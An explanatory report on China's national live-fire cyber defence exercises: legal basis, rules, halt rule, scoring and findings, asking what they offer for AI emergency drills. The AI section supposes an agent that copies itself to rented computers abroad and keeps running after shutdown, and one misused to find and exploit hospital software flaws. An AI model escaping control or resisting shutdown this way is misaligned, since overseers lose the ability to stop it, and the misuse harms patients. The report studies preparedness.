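# China's live-fire cyber defence exercises as a model for AI emergency drills

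## What is a live-fire cyber exercise, and who runs China's?

In a live-fire cyber exercise, authorised teams carry out real attacks on computer networks while defenders try to detect and stop them. China's exercises last a week or two and mostly target systems in use at government departments, banks, hospitals and power companies, which try to keep the attackers out. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the national police, has led national exercises of this kind since 2016. The number of participating organisations rose from a handful that year to a hundred or more in 2019.

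Much of the public detail comes from companies that sell services for the exercises. Qi'anxin's *紫队视角下的实战攻防演习组织* (2019), a handbook for organisers from one of China's largest security firms, describes who takes part. An attack team usually has three to five people, most of them from security companies, and tries to gain control of a target system or reach the data inside. The defence team consists of the owner's technical staff, often with hired help from security companies. The organisers decide on the targets, watch the attackers' traffic, score both sides and can halt an attack. Qi'anxin drew on more than 200 exercises for the handbook, so it knows the procedure well, but it also has an obvious interest in praising the results. The handbook is therefore better evidence of who does what than of whether the exercises help.

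### Four ways to rehearse the same emergency

Suppose hackers have got into the control room of a regional power grid. An emergency planner could rehearse for this in at least four ways.

The cheapest kind of exercise is a tabletop. Grid managers, police and ministry officials sit in a room and talk through their decisions, while an organiser hands them injects, which are pieces of news or evidence that force a decision, such as a report that two cities have lost power or a call from a journalist. Because no real system is involved, a tabletop can cover disasters that nobody could stage, and it can bring a minister and an engineer together. But it relies on what the players believe about their own organisations. If a manager says the backup control room takes over within ten minutes, the exercise doesn't test whether it does.

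In a functional exercise, the same people go to their usual posts and do their actual emergency jobs. The duty officer calls the number in the plan, the backup crew reports in, and the written report goes up to the ministry. This tends to expose wrong phone numbers and disputes over who may order what. The attack is still imaginary, though. The organisers tell the players that an intrusion has happened, so the exercise doesn't test whether anyone would have noticed it.

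A cyber range is a closed replica of a network on which attackers can carry out real attacks, such as wiping disks or tripping breakers, without affecting any customer. CSET's *Downrange*, a survey of Chinese ranges by a research centre at Georgetown University, describes an annual competition in Chengdu that brings together teams from the military, security firms and infrastructure operators. *Chinese Grid Operators Maintain Offensive Cyber Programs* (Talbert, 2026) reports that China Southern Power Grid, one of the two state grid companies, showed a range of its own in 2024. A range cannot include anything its builders did not know about, such as a test server that someone forgot to switch off years ago.

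An exercise on the working network tests the real configuration, the real alarms and the staff who happen to be on shift. But real customers depend on the service, so the organisers have to keep the attackers from doing much damage. Under the rules that Qi'anxin sets out, attackers may not use destructive malware, and they may flood a system with traffic only if the organisers authorise it. Such an exercise can show that an intruder could have shut down the grid, but the planner needs a range or a functional exercise to test how the company would cope with a three-day outage.

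A cyber exercise is "live-fire" if someone defends against a real attack, whether on a cyber range or a working network. China's national exercises are of interest mainly because they use working networks, which is riskier.

### Huwang, HVV and the colours of the teams

The Chinese name is *huwang* (护网), "protect the net", which practitioners shorten to HW or HVV, with the two Vs apparently standing in for a W. Qi'anxin (2022) used "HW" in a magazine headline about a mother-and-baby brand that climbed into its city's top five, and the title of cfanz.cn's *护网(HVV)技术详解* (2024) uses both *huwang* and HVV. Talbert describes "Protect the Net" as the ministry's framework for national live-fire exercises, which usually begin in July or August but can move with political events. The same abbreviations are also used for city and provincial exercises, so a company that reports a good result "in HVV"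 may not have taken part in the national one.

Team colours are not used consistently. In Western usage, the red team attacks and the blue team defends. Qi'anxin used the same colours in 2019, saying that most people in the industry did, and called the organisers the purple team. It warned that there was no strict rule and that some exercises reversed red and blue. Talbert reports that Chinese government agencies and major firms call the defenders red and the attackers blue.

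This usage probably comes from Chinese army exercises, in which the home side is red and a "blue force" at the Zhurihe training base in Inner Mongolia plays the foreign enemy. Talbert cites a 2018 Chinese article that compared the cyber teams of State Grid, the larger of the two grid companies, with that force. Readers can't tell which side won from "the red team won" unless they know which convention the writer was using. The terms "attack team", "defence team" and "organisers" avoid the problem.

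### The bodies involved

The Ministry of Public Security, which organises the exercises, also investigates real hacking. *Police step up efforts to crack down on hacking* (Yang, 2023) quotes the deputy head of its cybersecurity bureau on the police's "zero-tolerance" attitude to intrusion. The ministry also runs the multi-level protection system, which ranks networks from one to five by the harm a successful attack would do and imposes stricter duties on the higher ranks. Local police forces have their own specialists. For example, the Beijing Municipal Public Security Bureau's infrastructure protection centre has a budget of about 20.7 million yuan, or roughly $3 million, according to the bureau's *2026年度单位预算信息公开*.

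The **Cyberspace Administration of China** regulates the internet and coordinates cybersecurity policy across government. According to the introduction to CSIS's *习近平总书记关于网络强国的重要思想概论*, it is the office of a Communist Party commission, operating under a public name. On paper, it also coordinates the police ministry's work in this field.

The national computer emergency centre, **CNCERT**, is a technical body under the Cyberspace Administration. It collects incident reports, watches for attacks, issues warnings and helps coordinate the response.

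The **Ministry of Emergency Management** deals with floods, earthquakes, fires and industrial accidents. It becomes involved in cyber incidents once they have physical consequences, for example if an intruder caused an explosion at a chemical plant.

Other regulators hold live exercises. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees telecommunications, guided one for the Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei region in 2024. It involved 16 attack teams and 29 defence teams, according to Tianyi Cloud (2024), a company whose team won a prize there.

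The police ministry gained its leading role after several years of dispute with the Cyberspace Administration, a body founded only in 2014. Graham Webster and Paul Triolo describe the dispute in their introduction to DigiChina's *Translation* (2020) of the ministry's guidance on network protection. When the Cybersecurity Law took effect in 2017, the Cyberspace Administration was supposed to oversee the protection of critical infrastructure, but the police already had a decade-old compliance system and never fully gave it up. By 2020, Webster and Triolo judged that the ministry had gained significant ground and now "primarily owns" the issue. Rules that the government issued a year later at least partly support their judgment, since they have the ministry guide and supervise infrastructure protection under the Cyberspace Administration's overall coordination.

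### What the law requires and what the ministry adds

Chinese law sets extensive drill requirements for network owners, but it does not require them to let anyone attack their networks.

The basic statute is the Cybersecurity Law of November 2016, which the legislature amended in October 2025. The new version has been in force since 1 January 2026, and CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026) is a full English translation. The amendment raised most article numbers by two, including those of the provisions that matter for exercises. Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*, for instance, traces the old Article 40 to the new Article 42.

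| Provision | 2016 version | Since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Every network operator has an emergency plan | Art. 25 | Art. 27 |
| Nobody may illegally intrude into another's network | Art. 27 | Art. 29 |
| Critical infrastructure operators hold regular drills | Art. 34 | Art. 36 |
| Critical infrastructure operators test their security every year | Art. 38 | Art. 40 |
| The Cyberspace Administration organises drills for those operators | Art. 39 | Art. 41 |
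| National and industry bodies write emergency plans and drill them | Art. 53 | Art. 55 |

Critical information infrastructure is the legal term for networks whose failure would seriously harm national security, the economy or public welfare. Article 33 of the current law names energy, transport, water, finance and e-government among the sectors. An operator that neglects its drills can receive a warning and a fine of up to 100,000 yuan, or up to one million if it refuses to correct the problem. The maximum fine is now ten million yuan (about $1.5 million) for breaches with disastrous results, such as the loss of a system's main functions. Fang Yu notes in *迈入“智能时代”新阶段 看网络安全法的变与不变* that this maximum was previously one million.

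In 2021 the State Council, China's cabinet, added detailed regulations on critical infrastructure (English text in Creemers, Sacks and Webster, 2021, *Translation*). Article 15 makes an operator's security department responsible for regular emergency exercises, and Article 25 requires the regulator of each industry to organise drills as well. These provisions don't define "drill" any further or mention an attack team, so a company could meet all these duties with a tabletop exercise.

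The ministry's live exercises have a different legal basis. Article 3 of the regulations gives it the power to guide and supervise, and Article 28 obliges operators to cooperate with police inspections, though it is unclear from the text whether an exercise counts as an inspection. Article 31 bans penetration testing, meaning attempts to break into a system to find its weaknesses, on critical infrastructure without approval from the Cyberspace Administration, the police ministry, the industry's regulator or the operator. Because the list uses "or", the ministry could, read literally, approve an attack on a power company's network without asking the company. Qi'anxin describes a gentler practice, in which the organisers choose the targets or the participating organisations propose them.

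The only explicit instruction to take part is in a document issued by the ministry itself, which DigiChina's *Guiding Opinions on Implementing the Cybersecurity Multi-Level Protection System* (2020) reproduces in Chinese and English. Under Part IV, section 3, industry regulators and network operators must cooperate with the inspections, contests and exercises that the police organise each year. The section also extends the duty to hold emergency drills beyond critical infrastructure to every network at level three or above in the protection system.

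The ministry sent the Guiding Opinions, which are not a law, to central government bodies and centrally owned state enterprises by letter in July 2020, and asked them to implement the contents in light of their own circumstances. These organisations would still find it hard to decline. The document provides for the police to summon managers who leave serious weaknesses unfixed, assess every locality's cybersecurity work once a year, and report the results to Party committees and governments. These measures may well matter more than a fine of 100,000 yuan to a state-owned company, whose senior managers owe their careers to the Party.

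The law requires the drills, but the ministry added the live attack, which it backs with its powers of supervision and approval. Copying the statute would therefore not be enough for another country to reproduce the Chinese exercises.

### When the emergency comes from an AI system

Two kinds of AI emergency come up in discussions of what governments should rehearse. **AI misuse** means people using an AI system to cause serious harm. For example, a criminal gang might use a model to search for flaws in hospital software and write code to exploit them, then lock the patient records of forty hospitals in one night. **Loss of control** means the people responsible for an AI system can no longer reliably direct, contain or stop it. A company might give an AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks by itself) the passwords to its data centre, then discover that the agent has copied itself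 to rented computers abroad and is still working after engineers shut down the original.

The hospital case is close to what the Chinese exercises already rehearse, because it involves human attackers, networks with known owners, and a police force responsible for dealing with both. If a gang instead used the model to design a pathogen, the defence team would have no network to defend.

Loss of control breaks more of the assumptions behind a network exercise. Attack teams in China stop when the organisers tell them to, work through channels the organisers can watch, and hand over a list of what they did. The organisers can let them attack a working network only because of these conditions, none of which holds in the data-centre example. The company is also both the victim and the source of the trouble, whereas a network exercise puts those roles on opposite sides. Which parts of a network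 exercise would still work if the emergency came from an AI system?

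## How is one of these exercises run, from permission to repair?

The fullest public account of how these exercises are run is a 2019 handbook by the vendor Qi'anxin. It describes common practice rather than official rules, which the Ministry of Public Security does not seem to have published. Qi'anxin also wrote it for several kinds of event, including those that industry regulators and large companies hold for themselves, so any single detail may not apply to the national exercise.

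According to the March 2021 issue of Qi'anxin's magazine, the firm launched an exercise service the year the handbook came out. Customers get staff to organise the exercise and a software platform that records the attacks and shows them on a large screen. In the handbook, the company advises organisers to set up such a platform. Later documents and official ones confirm much, but not all, of the account.

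### Planning: the command post and the targets

Qi'anxin divides an exercise into planning, preparation, the contest and a review. Planning starts with the command post, where leaders of the organising body sit with technical experts and make the most serious decisions, such as whether to stop an attack. A working group below it runs the exercise day to day.

This working group includes the attack and defence teams, along with people who take neither side. Technical support staff run the platform, monitor the traffic and can block an attack. Experts check whether a claimed break-in is real and how serious it is. Judges patrol the attackers' room, watch for rule violations and award points. A logistics group manages the rooms, cameras and food, and keeps medical staff on hand. Attackers, defenders and the command post work in separate places.

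The planners then choose the targets. They usually pick critical infrastructure, important business systems or public websites, and leave out systems that hold state secrets. An attack may end only at one of these targets, but the attackers can choose their own route. If the target is a bank's payment system, they may come in through a branch office, a staff training site or a supplier.

Attackers' freedom to choose their methods seems to be standard. The *2022 White Paper on the Live-Fire Capabilities of Cybersecurity Talents* (CSET translation, 2023), written with guidance from a Chinese Education Ministry committee, allows attackers to use "any suitable attack paths" as long as business systems stay stable. A security company was among its lead drafters, so the paper is not a fully independent check on Qi'anxin.

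Letting attackers choose their own route makes the exercise realistic, because an intruder who can't get past a well-guarded headquarters will try a subsidiary. It also raises a problem of permission, because the bank knows about the exercise but the firm that maintains its software may not. Qi'anxin's handbook requires attackers to report to the command post when they exploit weaknesses along the way and forbids them to do damage there, but it doesn't explain who asks the software firm for permission.

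Some local drills are less open-ended. The Shenzhen government's *2021年深圳市党政机关网络安全应急演练项目需求方案* (2021) is a tender for a contractor to run a broad security test of some Party and government bodies, followed by a penetration test of systems the city would then pick as targets. The testers had to record their evidence and submit it through an audited platform, much as Qi'anxin recommends. But the contractor also had to write a script and film the emergency response, so the drill would be partly staged even though it used real attacks.

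The planners also set the hours of attack. Qi'anxin's default in 2019 was eight hours a day on working days, with round-the-clock attacks as an option. Real intruders have no reason to limit themselves to working hours, and defenders who know when the attacks stop each day can stop watching too. By 2021, the company was reporting that exercises had grown longer every year and that defenders had to keep watch day and night.

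### What attackers may not do

The rules forbid some methods outright and others unless the command post agrees.

| Forbidden | What the ban protects |
|---|---|
| Bribing the defenders' staff | The staff, and the value of the result, since a successful bribe reveals little about the network |
| Breaking into buildings, or cutting or tapping outside fibre-optic cables | People on site, and other customers who share the cables |
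| Using radio jammers or similar equipment | The target's normal operation, and other radio users nearby |
| Using code that spreads by itself, deletes files or crashes servers | The owner's data, and networks outside the exercise |
| Flooding a system with traffic without permission | Customers who need the service that day |
| Altering a web page without permission | Visitors, who might take the change for a real attack |
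| Leaking data or keeping hidden access | The owner, during the exercise and after it |

Qi'anxin explains only some of these bans. It says that the bans on bribery, physical intrusion and jamming keep the results genuine, and that the limit on traffic floods protects normal business. The other reasons in the table are inferences from what would go wrong without the bans.

Attackers are still allowed to deceive people, and fake emails and false identities were already common in exercises by 2019. A team may trick a technician into giving up a password, but it may not pay for one. A company could therefore do well in the exercise and still be easy to break into if its night-shift technician would sell a password for 50,000 yuan.

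A team that gains control of a website has to ask the command post before changing anything. If the command post agrees, it supplies a harmless picture and names the page where the team may put it. The defenders then have to notice the picture and investigate how it got there. The command post also supplies the software that attackers use to control the machines they have entered, presumably so that it knows in advance what the software can do.

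### How each side earns points

Attackers score points for gaining control of the target and for other things they reach on the way, including account details and systems that control many others, such as the one that manages staff logins. The judges consider how serious the effect was, how long the attack took and how many weaknesses the team found. A team that breaks the rules loses points. The handbook lists these categories without point values, so a reader cannot tell from it whether three small break-ins are worth as much as one large one.

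Defenders earn points for detecting an attack, removing the intruder, handling the emergency, tracing the attackers and writing a good report afterwards. Speed also counts. A defence team can therefore fail to protect its target and still score respectably, which makes sense if the purpose is to test the whole response.

The points for tracing attackers have strongly influenced how defenders behave. Qi'anxin's magazine describes tracing as one of the main ways for defenders to gain extra points. Under the stricter rules of 2021, they had to find out who had attacked, how the attackers had got in and what they had done inside. The company recommends planting decoys, such as false accounts that only an intruder would try to use. Its most extreme suggestion is that defenders take control of the attackers' own computer. The handbook likewise lets organisers award points for a counter-attack.

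In an exercise, the target of a counter-attack is a team of consultants, but real intruders often work through computers taken over from somebody else. A defender who keeps the habits of the exercise might therefore break into another victim's network, which could itself be illegal. Tracing also carries a risk for the defenders. During a 2020 exercise, according to the magazine, an attack team set out its own decoys for the people tracing it, captured some of their passwords and used them to get back in.

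Scoring can also encourage the wrong kind of caution. Qi'anxin complains that some government bodies defended themselves by shutting down business systems and blocking internet addresses. Switching off a target keeps attackers from capturing it but also stops the public from using it. The 2019 handbook mentions deductions for defenders without explaining what they are for, and none of its scoring categories covers keeping the service running. If the organisers want defenders to protect the service, they need to deduct points for unnecessary downtime.

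### Preparation: permission, people and recording

Large companies usually get about two months' notice that they will have to defend their networks, according to Qi'anxin's magazine. They use the time to list their systems, close unneeded connections and perhaps hold a rehearsal. The magazine says organisations draw on every internal and external resource they have, which is clearly not how they normally work. So although the exercise takes place on a company's real network, it tests defences that are near their best.

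The attackers need permission because their intrusions would otherwise be illegal under the Cybersecurity Law. Under the handbook's procedure, the organisers formally authorise the attack teams and notify their own superiors and regulators, such as the police and the cyberspace authorities. They check the skills and backgrounds of participants on both sides and explain the rules to them. Outside staff sign confidentiality agreements.

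No published ministry rule seems to cover this step for the exercises specifically. The closest rules govern police inspections, which may include penetration tests. Xinhua's *公安部发布《公安机关网络空间安全监督检查办法》* (2026) summarises the current version, which took effect on 1 October 2026. Only police at city level or above may organise such tests remotely, and officers must keep any secrets they learn. The previous version, available in English as DigiChina's *Regulations on Internet Security Supervision and Inspection by Public Security Bodies* (2018), was in force when Qi'anxin wrote its handbook.

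The ministry's consultation draft of the new rules has more detail, and much of it resembles the handbook. It required police to tell a network's owner the time and scope of a remote penetration test beforehand and to avoid disrupting the network. Police also had to vet outside testers and supervise them throughout. Officers and testers had to sign a record of the work.

The draft let city police run these remote tests only on systems outside critical infrastructure, but critical infrastructure is the main target of the national exercise. Xinhua's summary of the final rules doesn't mention this restriction, and neither the draft nor the summary mentions the exercises. The legal basis for attacking a power company's network is therefore more likely the separate approval that the 2021 infrastructure regulations require for penetration tests.

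Once the attackers have permission, the organisers monitor everything they do. Each attacker gets a dedicated computer with monitoring software and a screen recorder. Cameras cover the room, and the platform records all the attack team's traffic. The white paper similarly describes the attacks as "controllable and auditable". Judges can use these recordings to check a claim, and defenders later use them to help find whatever the attackers left behind. The defenders' main precaution is a backup, which they have to confirm before the contest starts.

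The organisers also assign network addresses to the attackers, because real criminals and spies remain active during an exercise. In an advertisement for one of its products, Qi'anxin reports that defenders in a ministry's 2020 exercise traced one intrusion to OceanLotus, a real hacking group that security researchers have linked to Vietnam. A defence team that assumes every alarm is part of the exercise could miss such a group. With a list of the assigned addresses, the command post can at least confirm that an intruder is not one of its own attackers.

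Organising all this takes relatively little staff time. Qi'anxin spent 1,463 working days organising 56 exercises between 2018 and mid-2019, or about 26 days per exercise. The figure excludes time spent by the attackers, the defenders and the organising body's staff.

But many of those other people may come from the same company. During the 2020 exercises, Qi'anxin assigned more than 3,000 experts to defence and worked for over half of the participating organisations. It also has its own attack team, as well as the platform it sells to organisers. The handbook expects several security firms to supply attackers, which gives rivals a reason to watch one another. It has no rule against a firm working on more than one side of the same exercise, though an outside organiser would probably want one.

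### The contest and the halt rule

The contest opens with a meeting of about half an hour where leaders give speeches, the organisers repeat the rules and the attack teams draw lots for their groups. Everyone signs in each day so no team can quietly swap a weak member for a stronger one.

From then on, whenever an attack team finds a way in, it saves its evidence and submits it through the platform to the experts and judges. The defenders record the attacks they notice and how they responded. Screens in the command hall show the state of the systems and the running score, and the organisers write a daily report.

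The most important safeguard is the halt rule. If a system in the exercise develops a problem, the defence team takes the temporary measures in its emergency plan and informs the command post, which tells the attackers to stop at once. If the defenders can't repair the fault, the organisers send their own emergency staff to help. As Qi'anxin words it, the rule applies to any problem in a participating system, so nobody first has to prove that the attackers caused it.

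The technical support staff can act directly on less serious trouble. They compare the recorded traffic with the rules, block an attack that breaks them and pass the case to a person for a decision. The team then receives a formal notice.

The halt rule works only if the attack stops when the attackers do. A program that copied itself from machine to machine would keep spreading even after the attackers obeyed the command post's order to stop, so the halt rule depends on the ban on self-spreading code. The rule also depends on someone noticing the fault quickly and on the attackers answering their messages, which is one reason to put them in a room with a judge.

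A halt comes after something has gone wrong, but by 2021 Qi'anxin had added an earlier check. When attackers are about to cross an important boundary or enter a core business system, the experts and the owner review how the business is running and decide whether the team may continue. This makes the exercise less realistic, since the owner learns how far the attackers have come, but for a hospital or a power grid the added safety still seems worth it.

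### An invented intrusion

Suppose a city water company has to defend the system that schedules its pumps. An attack team of four has ten working days to gain control of the system.

On the second day, the attacking team gets into an old server that a subsidiary's customers use to book plumbers. The server isn't a target, but the team may choose its own route to a target, so it is allowed to go through the server. It must tell the command post what it has done. Customers are still using the server, so the team leaves its contents alone. The command post decides not to tell the defenders about the attack, so that they have to detect it themselves.

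On the fourth day, the attackers reach the system that manages staff logins. They submit screenshots, which the experts compare with the recorded traffic before confirming the break-in. The judges award many points, since whoever controls the logins can enter most of the company's other systems.

That afternoon, an analyst on the defence team notices an administrator logging in from the subsidiary, where that administrator has never worked. The shift leader could disconnect the whole office network, which would probably remove the attackers but would also cut off the customer hotline. Instead, the shift leader blocks one account and one server, hoping that the attackers have no other access. The defence team earns points for detection and response, and the attackers lose two days, but they still have a second account that the defenders haven't noticed.

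On the seventh day, the attackers reach the boundary between the office network and the network that controls the pumps, where they have to ask permission to continue. The experts telephone the company's chief engineer, who knows about the exercise but has agreed not to help the defence team. The city is in a heatwave, and one of the three main pumps is out for maintenance. The experts and the engineer let the attackers cross the boundary and show that they could send commands to the pumps, but not send any.

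The next morning, the team records the proof it needs. Twenty-five minutes later, a screen in the control room freezes. The duty engineer switches the pumps to manual control and calls the command post, which stops the attack without waiting to find out whose fault it was. Around noon, the engineers discover that a routine software update caused the freeze. The handbook has no procedure for restarting after a halt, so the command post uses its own judgment. It asks the company to confirm that the pumps are running normally and the backups are intact, then lets the contest resume at two o'clock.

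At the end, the attackers have points for the pump system, the login system and the old server, with a small deduction for reporting the server half a day late. The defenders have points for noticing the false administrator and for limiting the damage without closing the hotline. They get only part of the credit for tracing because they worked out that the attackers came through the subsidiary, but not how the attackers kept their access after the first account was gone.

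### Review: clean-up, ranking and repair

Under the handbook's procedure, the organisers begin the review by collecting a report from each side and restoring every system to normal, before any prizes are awarded. They remove the attackers' hidden ways into the systems, cancel the accounts that the attackers used or created, and withdraw the attackers' network access. They also wipe the attackers' computers.

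Repair relies heavily on the attackers telling the truth about what they did. According to Qi'anxin's later account, they are asked to list their full route, every place they put a malicious program and any code they changed. The organisers check the list against the recorded traffic. At the water company, the team might list three accounts while the recording shows a fourth that everyone had forgotten. An opening missing from both the list and the recording would stay in the network, where a criminal could find it later.

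The organisers also end up with a dangerously detailed description of how to break into every participant. The handbook instructs them to collect and deal with the exercise data but sets no date for destroying it. The draft police rules on inspections are stricter, requiring outside testers to hand the material to the police or delete it when the police tell them to. That stops the testers from keeping it, but the police may build up a collection of their own.

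The judges then rank the attack teams and the defenders. At a closing meeting, participants report on their experience and the best teams receive trophies and certificates. The organisers may also turn their recordings into a film for the defending organisations to show their staff. A ranking gives managers a reason to care, but it compares organisations that may have faced different attackers and defended very different systems, so the water company's rank would mean little to its customers.

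The organisers' experts go through the attack data and send each defender a report on what happened and what it should change. They press for the repairs, and the defender has to report back on the results. The 2019 handbook sets no deadline for this and requires no second test, so a company could presumably satisfy the organisers with a written reply alone. Two years later, Qi'anxin included a retest of the repairs and told organisations with especially serious problems to redesign their defences.

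Qi'anxin sells such redesigns. The same issue of its magazine contains a dramatised account of an exercise at a factory, which ends with the head of the winning attack team offering the defeated client a complete new security architecture. The client may well need one, but when the attackers' employer also sells the fix, the owner has good reason to get a second opinion on how much to spend.

A repair can also be too narrow. The water company could switch off the old server within a day and truthfully report that it had removed the weakness, but still not know why nobody had been looking after the server or how many others like it there were. Nie Jun, the head of Qi'anxin's own network security department, sets out a fuller review in the magazine. Nie asks whether staff knew their duties, whether a technical measure could catch the whole class of problem, and whether the security team had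 enough people and money. Nie also asks whether a procedure was missing or, if one existed, whether anyone would notice when staff ignored it. Nie suggests measuring progress by the share of problems solved, the number the organisation found by itself and the number that came back.

The pressure on a company to carry out a repair order depends on who organised the exercise. The police ministry can use its power to summon managers. For inspections, the draft police rules let officers send warning letters to the company and to its industry regulator. Xinhua lists such letters and penalties among the measures in the final version. If a company organises its own exercise, the repairs depend on whether its managers are willing to pay for them.

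## What have the exercises found since 2016, and have they made networks safer?

Attackers in the exercises have found ways into thousands of important systems, often through weaknesses that the owners could have fixed. The organisations that take part have probably become better at noticing intruders. It is much harder to say whether Chinese networks as a whole are safer, because the Ministry of Public Security doesn't seem to publish the exercises' results. Most of the available figures come from the vendor Qi'anxin.

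### From a trial to a yearly routine

In April 2016 Xi Jinping told officials that cybersecurity was essentially a contest between attackers and defenders. The first national exercise took place that year. Qi'anxin's magazine describes the early rounds as a trial period when China borrowed from foreign exercises such as Cyber Storm in the United States. According to Qi'anxin's handbook, the exercises became part of the security preparations for major public events in 2017. In 2018 they spread to individual industries and regions.

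Public information is scarce after 2019. The latest published participation figure for the national exercise still seems to be from that year, when a hundred or more organisations took part, up from a handful in 2016. Qi'anxin reported in 2021 that participation had grown every year. The latest official sign of the programme is a ministry meeting about it in June 2025, where, Talbert reports, the ministry told police forces to strengthen the protection of critical infrastructure and the security testing of important systems. Writing in June 2026, Talbert expected the next annual meeting within weeks.

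The length of recent rounds is uncertain too. BestHub's *What Is China's "Huwang" Cybersecurity Exercise*, a reposted blog article, puts the national exercise at two to three weeks, provincial exercises at about two weeks and exercises within an industry at about one. This is weak evidence, but it fits Qi'anxin's remark that rounds were getting longer.

Exercises below the national level have become common. Botcrawl's *Chinese Cyber Attack Training Exposes Government Network Weaknesses and Red Team Tactics* summarises slides that an anonymous practitioner presented at a conference in Changsha. According to the slides, Chinese government bodies went through more than 46 defence exercises in 2025, more of them in September than in any other month. That figure includes many kinds of exercise across the country, so it does not show how many organisations joined the national one.

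Published accounts of the 2025 exercise don't seem to mention AI, but there is some indirect evidence of its use in the exercises. Defenders have had machine-learning tools for years. In its magazine in 2021, Qi'anxin advertised server software that learns which programs normally run on a machine and raises an alarm when any other program runs. The company said the software had repeatedly helped defence teams catch attacks through unknown flaws. On the attacking side, CSET found in 2022 that a cyber range in Guiyang, which has supported national exercises according to an official Chinese magazine, was also working on using AI to plan attacks. CSET could not find details of how this would work.

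Real attackers have moved faster. *Blue Teaming Construction Insights from 2025 Threat Landscape Observations*, by another Chinese security firm, NSFOCUS, describes a group that tricked staff at cryptocurrency companies with fake live video of their own executives. The exercise rules permit deception, so they would seem to allow this trick too. Attack teams in 2025 probably at least used language models to write fake emails, but nobody appears to have published an account of it.

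### How the attackers changed their methods

In 2016 attackers concentrated on the places where an organisation's network meets the internet. These direct attacks still generally worked in 2017, and once inside, attackers could usually move from one machine to the next without much trouble.

Defenders got much better at detecting and tracing attacks in 2018, according to Qi'anxin, and attackers became stealthier in response. They impersonated employees, set up fake Wi-Fi networks and hid their traffic in encrypted connections. They also began to break in through suppliers, whose connections the target already trusts.

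By 2019 defence teams were widely using decoys, traffic analysis and lists of approved programs. Attack teams used more phishing, which tricks people with fake messages into giving up a password or opening a malicious file. They also used zero-day flaws, which a product's maker doesn't yet know about and so hasn't fixed.

In 2020 many of those flaws were in the security products themselves, and attack teams found new ones in products from several security firms. Companies whose staff work from home, for example, need a login gateway that anyone on the internet can reach, and a flaw in it can let an attacker straight into the internal network. According to Qi'anxin's magazine, which does not name the firms, people joked that the exercise was mainly a test of the security equipment.

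One national database offers a partial check on this. According to Qi'anxin's count of its public entries, the database had recorded 122 high-severity flaws in security products in 2020 by October, already more than in any earlier full year. The exercises may have caused part of the rise, since people who look harder for flaws find more of them. But the flaws existed regardless, in products that customers had bought to keep intruders out.

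### What the attackers found

In the 56 exercises that Qi'anxin helped organise between 2018 and mid-2019, attackers showed they could take control of more than 2,300 core systems or servers, an average of about 41 per exercise. The exercises covered ministries, local governments, banks, energy companies, hospitals and the tobacco industry, so the figures aren't for the national exercise alone.

The total is hard to interpret because it combines business databases and the servers that control staff logins with test systems, which may hold nothing of value. The slides that Botcrawl summarises rank targets by value, with population databases among the highest and badly isolated test systems among the lowest. The handbook also omits how many systems the attackers tried to enter. The same total would be alarming if they tried 3,000, but would mean that most of the defences held if they tried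 100,000.

Qi'anxin also reports that problems inside internal networks made up 47% of the weaknesses found in the 2020 exercises, more than any other kind. Most were unpatched flaws. The company doesn't explain how it counted or which exercises it included, but the result is believable because many organisations patch internet-facing machines first and treat everything behind the firewall as safe. An attacker who steals one password can then exploit flaws that other organisations patched years ago.

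In 2021 Qi'anxin's magazine listed ten weaknesses that kept coming up.

| Weakness | What typically goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Ordinary flaws in internet-facing systems | Owners leave known flaws in web and email software, which give attackers their first way in |
| Leaked information | Attackers find network plans, staff details and passwords online |
| Forgotten systems | An old server still faces the internet, but nobody maintains it |
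| Poor separation inside the network | An intruder in a branch office can reach headquarters |
| Thin protection for outside connections | One stolen password opens the remote-access system, or a firewall lets anything connect to anything |
| Weak detection inside the network | Staff can't pick out the real attack among more than a thousand alarms a second |
| Unpatched internal machines and poorly guarded control systems | An attacker who takes over a system that manages many others gains all of them |
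| Flaws in security products | The equipment that should stop the attacker lets the attacker in |
| Poor control of suppliers | Attackers come in through a software company or an outside contractor |
| Careless staff and too few specialists | Even IT administrators open malicious attachments |

Most of this list is routine maintenance. Patching servers and finding out which ones a company owns require no secret technology, though both jobs are tedious in an organisation with thousands of machines. The exercises also exposed poor teamwork. According to the magazine, people used to joke that defenders communicated by shouting and dealt with attacks by hand.

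However, the list comes from Qi'anxin, which sells security products. The same issue advertises nine of them, including one against malicious email and another that checks for risks in suppliers' software. Qi'anxin probably didn't invent any of the ten weaknesses, but it had a reason to choose ones it could sell remedies for.

### Have networks become safer?

The change in the attackers' methods is the best sign of improvement. A zero-day flaw takes skill and time to find and is much less useful once a defender has seen it, so a team would be unlikely to use one on a bank that it could enter through a three-year-old flaw in the email server. If attackers need harder methods than they did in 2016, some of the easy ones have presumably stopped working.

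This evidence covers fewer organisations than it first seems to, because Qi'anxin's magazine credits the 2018 improvement to some of the organisations that had already taken part in an exercise. Attackers also had other reasons to change their methods. The security firms that supply the teams gain experience every year, and a team that brings a new flaw in a popular login gateway can use it against every participant that has that gateway. More advanced attacks therefore don't prove that the old ones had stopped working everywhere.

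The Beijing Winter Olympics of February 2022 tested Chinese defenders outside the exercises. Qi'anxin, the official security sponsor, says in the August issue of its magazine *网安 26 号院* (2022) that it protected the Games with "zero incidents". The company was judging its own work, but it would have been hard to hide a visible failure like the one at the Tokyo Games, where Qi'anxin says the official website was down for an hour. The result suggests that Chinese defenders can protect an important event when they have years to prepare and hundreds of experts on duty.

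Ordinary cities don't have that kind of protection. In the same issue, Zhang Long, a Qi'anxin vice-president, says a large Chinese city could not cope if attacks as intense as those on Ukraine hit a hundred or more of its critical systems at once, because each organisation defends itself separately and nobody plans for the city as a whole. The article then recommends a city security centre of the kind that Qi'anxin builds, so Zhang had a reason to sound pessimistic. But the admission, made six years after the exercises began, is awkward for a company that also credits them with rapid progress.

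Reports of real attacks don't show whether the exercises have made networks safer. In May 2025 criminals broke into a government service system in Guizhou province and caused losses of more than four million yuan, according to GMT8 Press' *The Ministry of Public Security released 6 typical cases* (2025). Police found that the people who built and ran the system had neglected their security duties. *Toward a fair and secure global cyberspace* (Xiao and Cao, 2025) repeats a Chinese accusation that the US National Security Agency had been attacking China's National Time Service Center since 2022. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on cases of cyberattacks* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), a reporter cites the Cyber Security Association of China's count of more than 600 attacks by foreign state groups on important Chinese institutions in 2024.

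Serious weaknesses remained after nine years of exercises, but these reports don't show whether the victims had ever taken part in one. They don't give a trend either, and the number of reported attacks can rise simply because defenders detect more of them.

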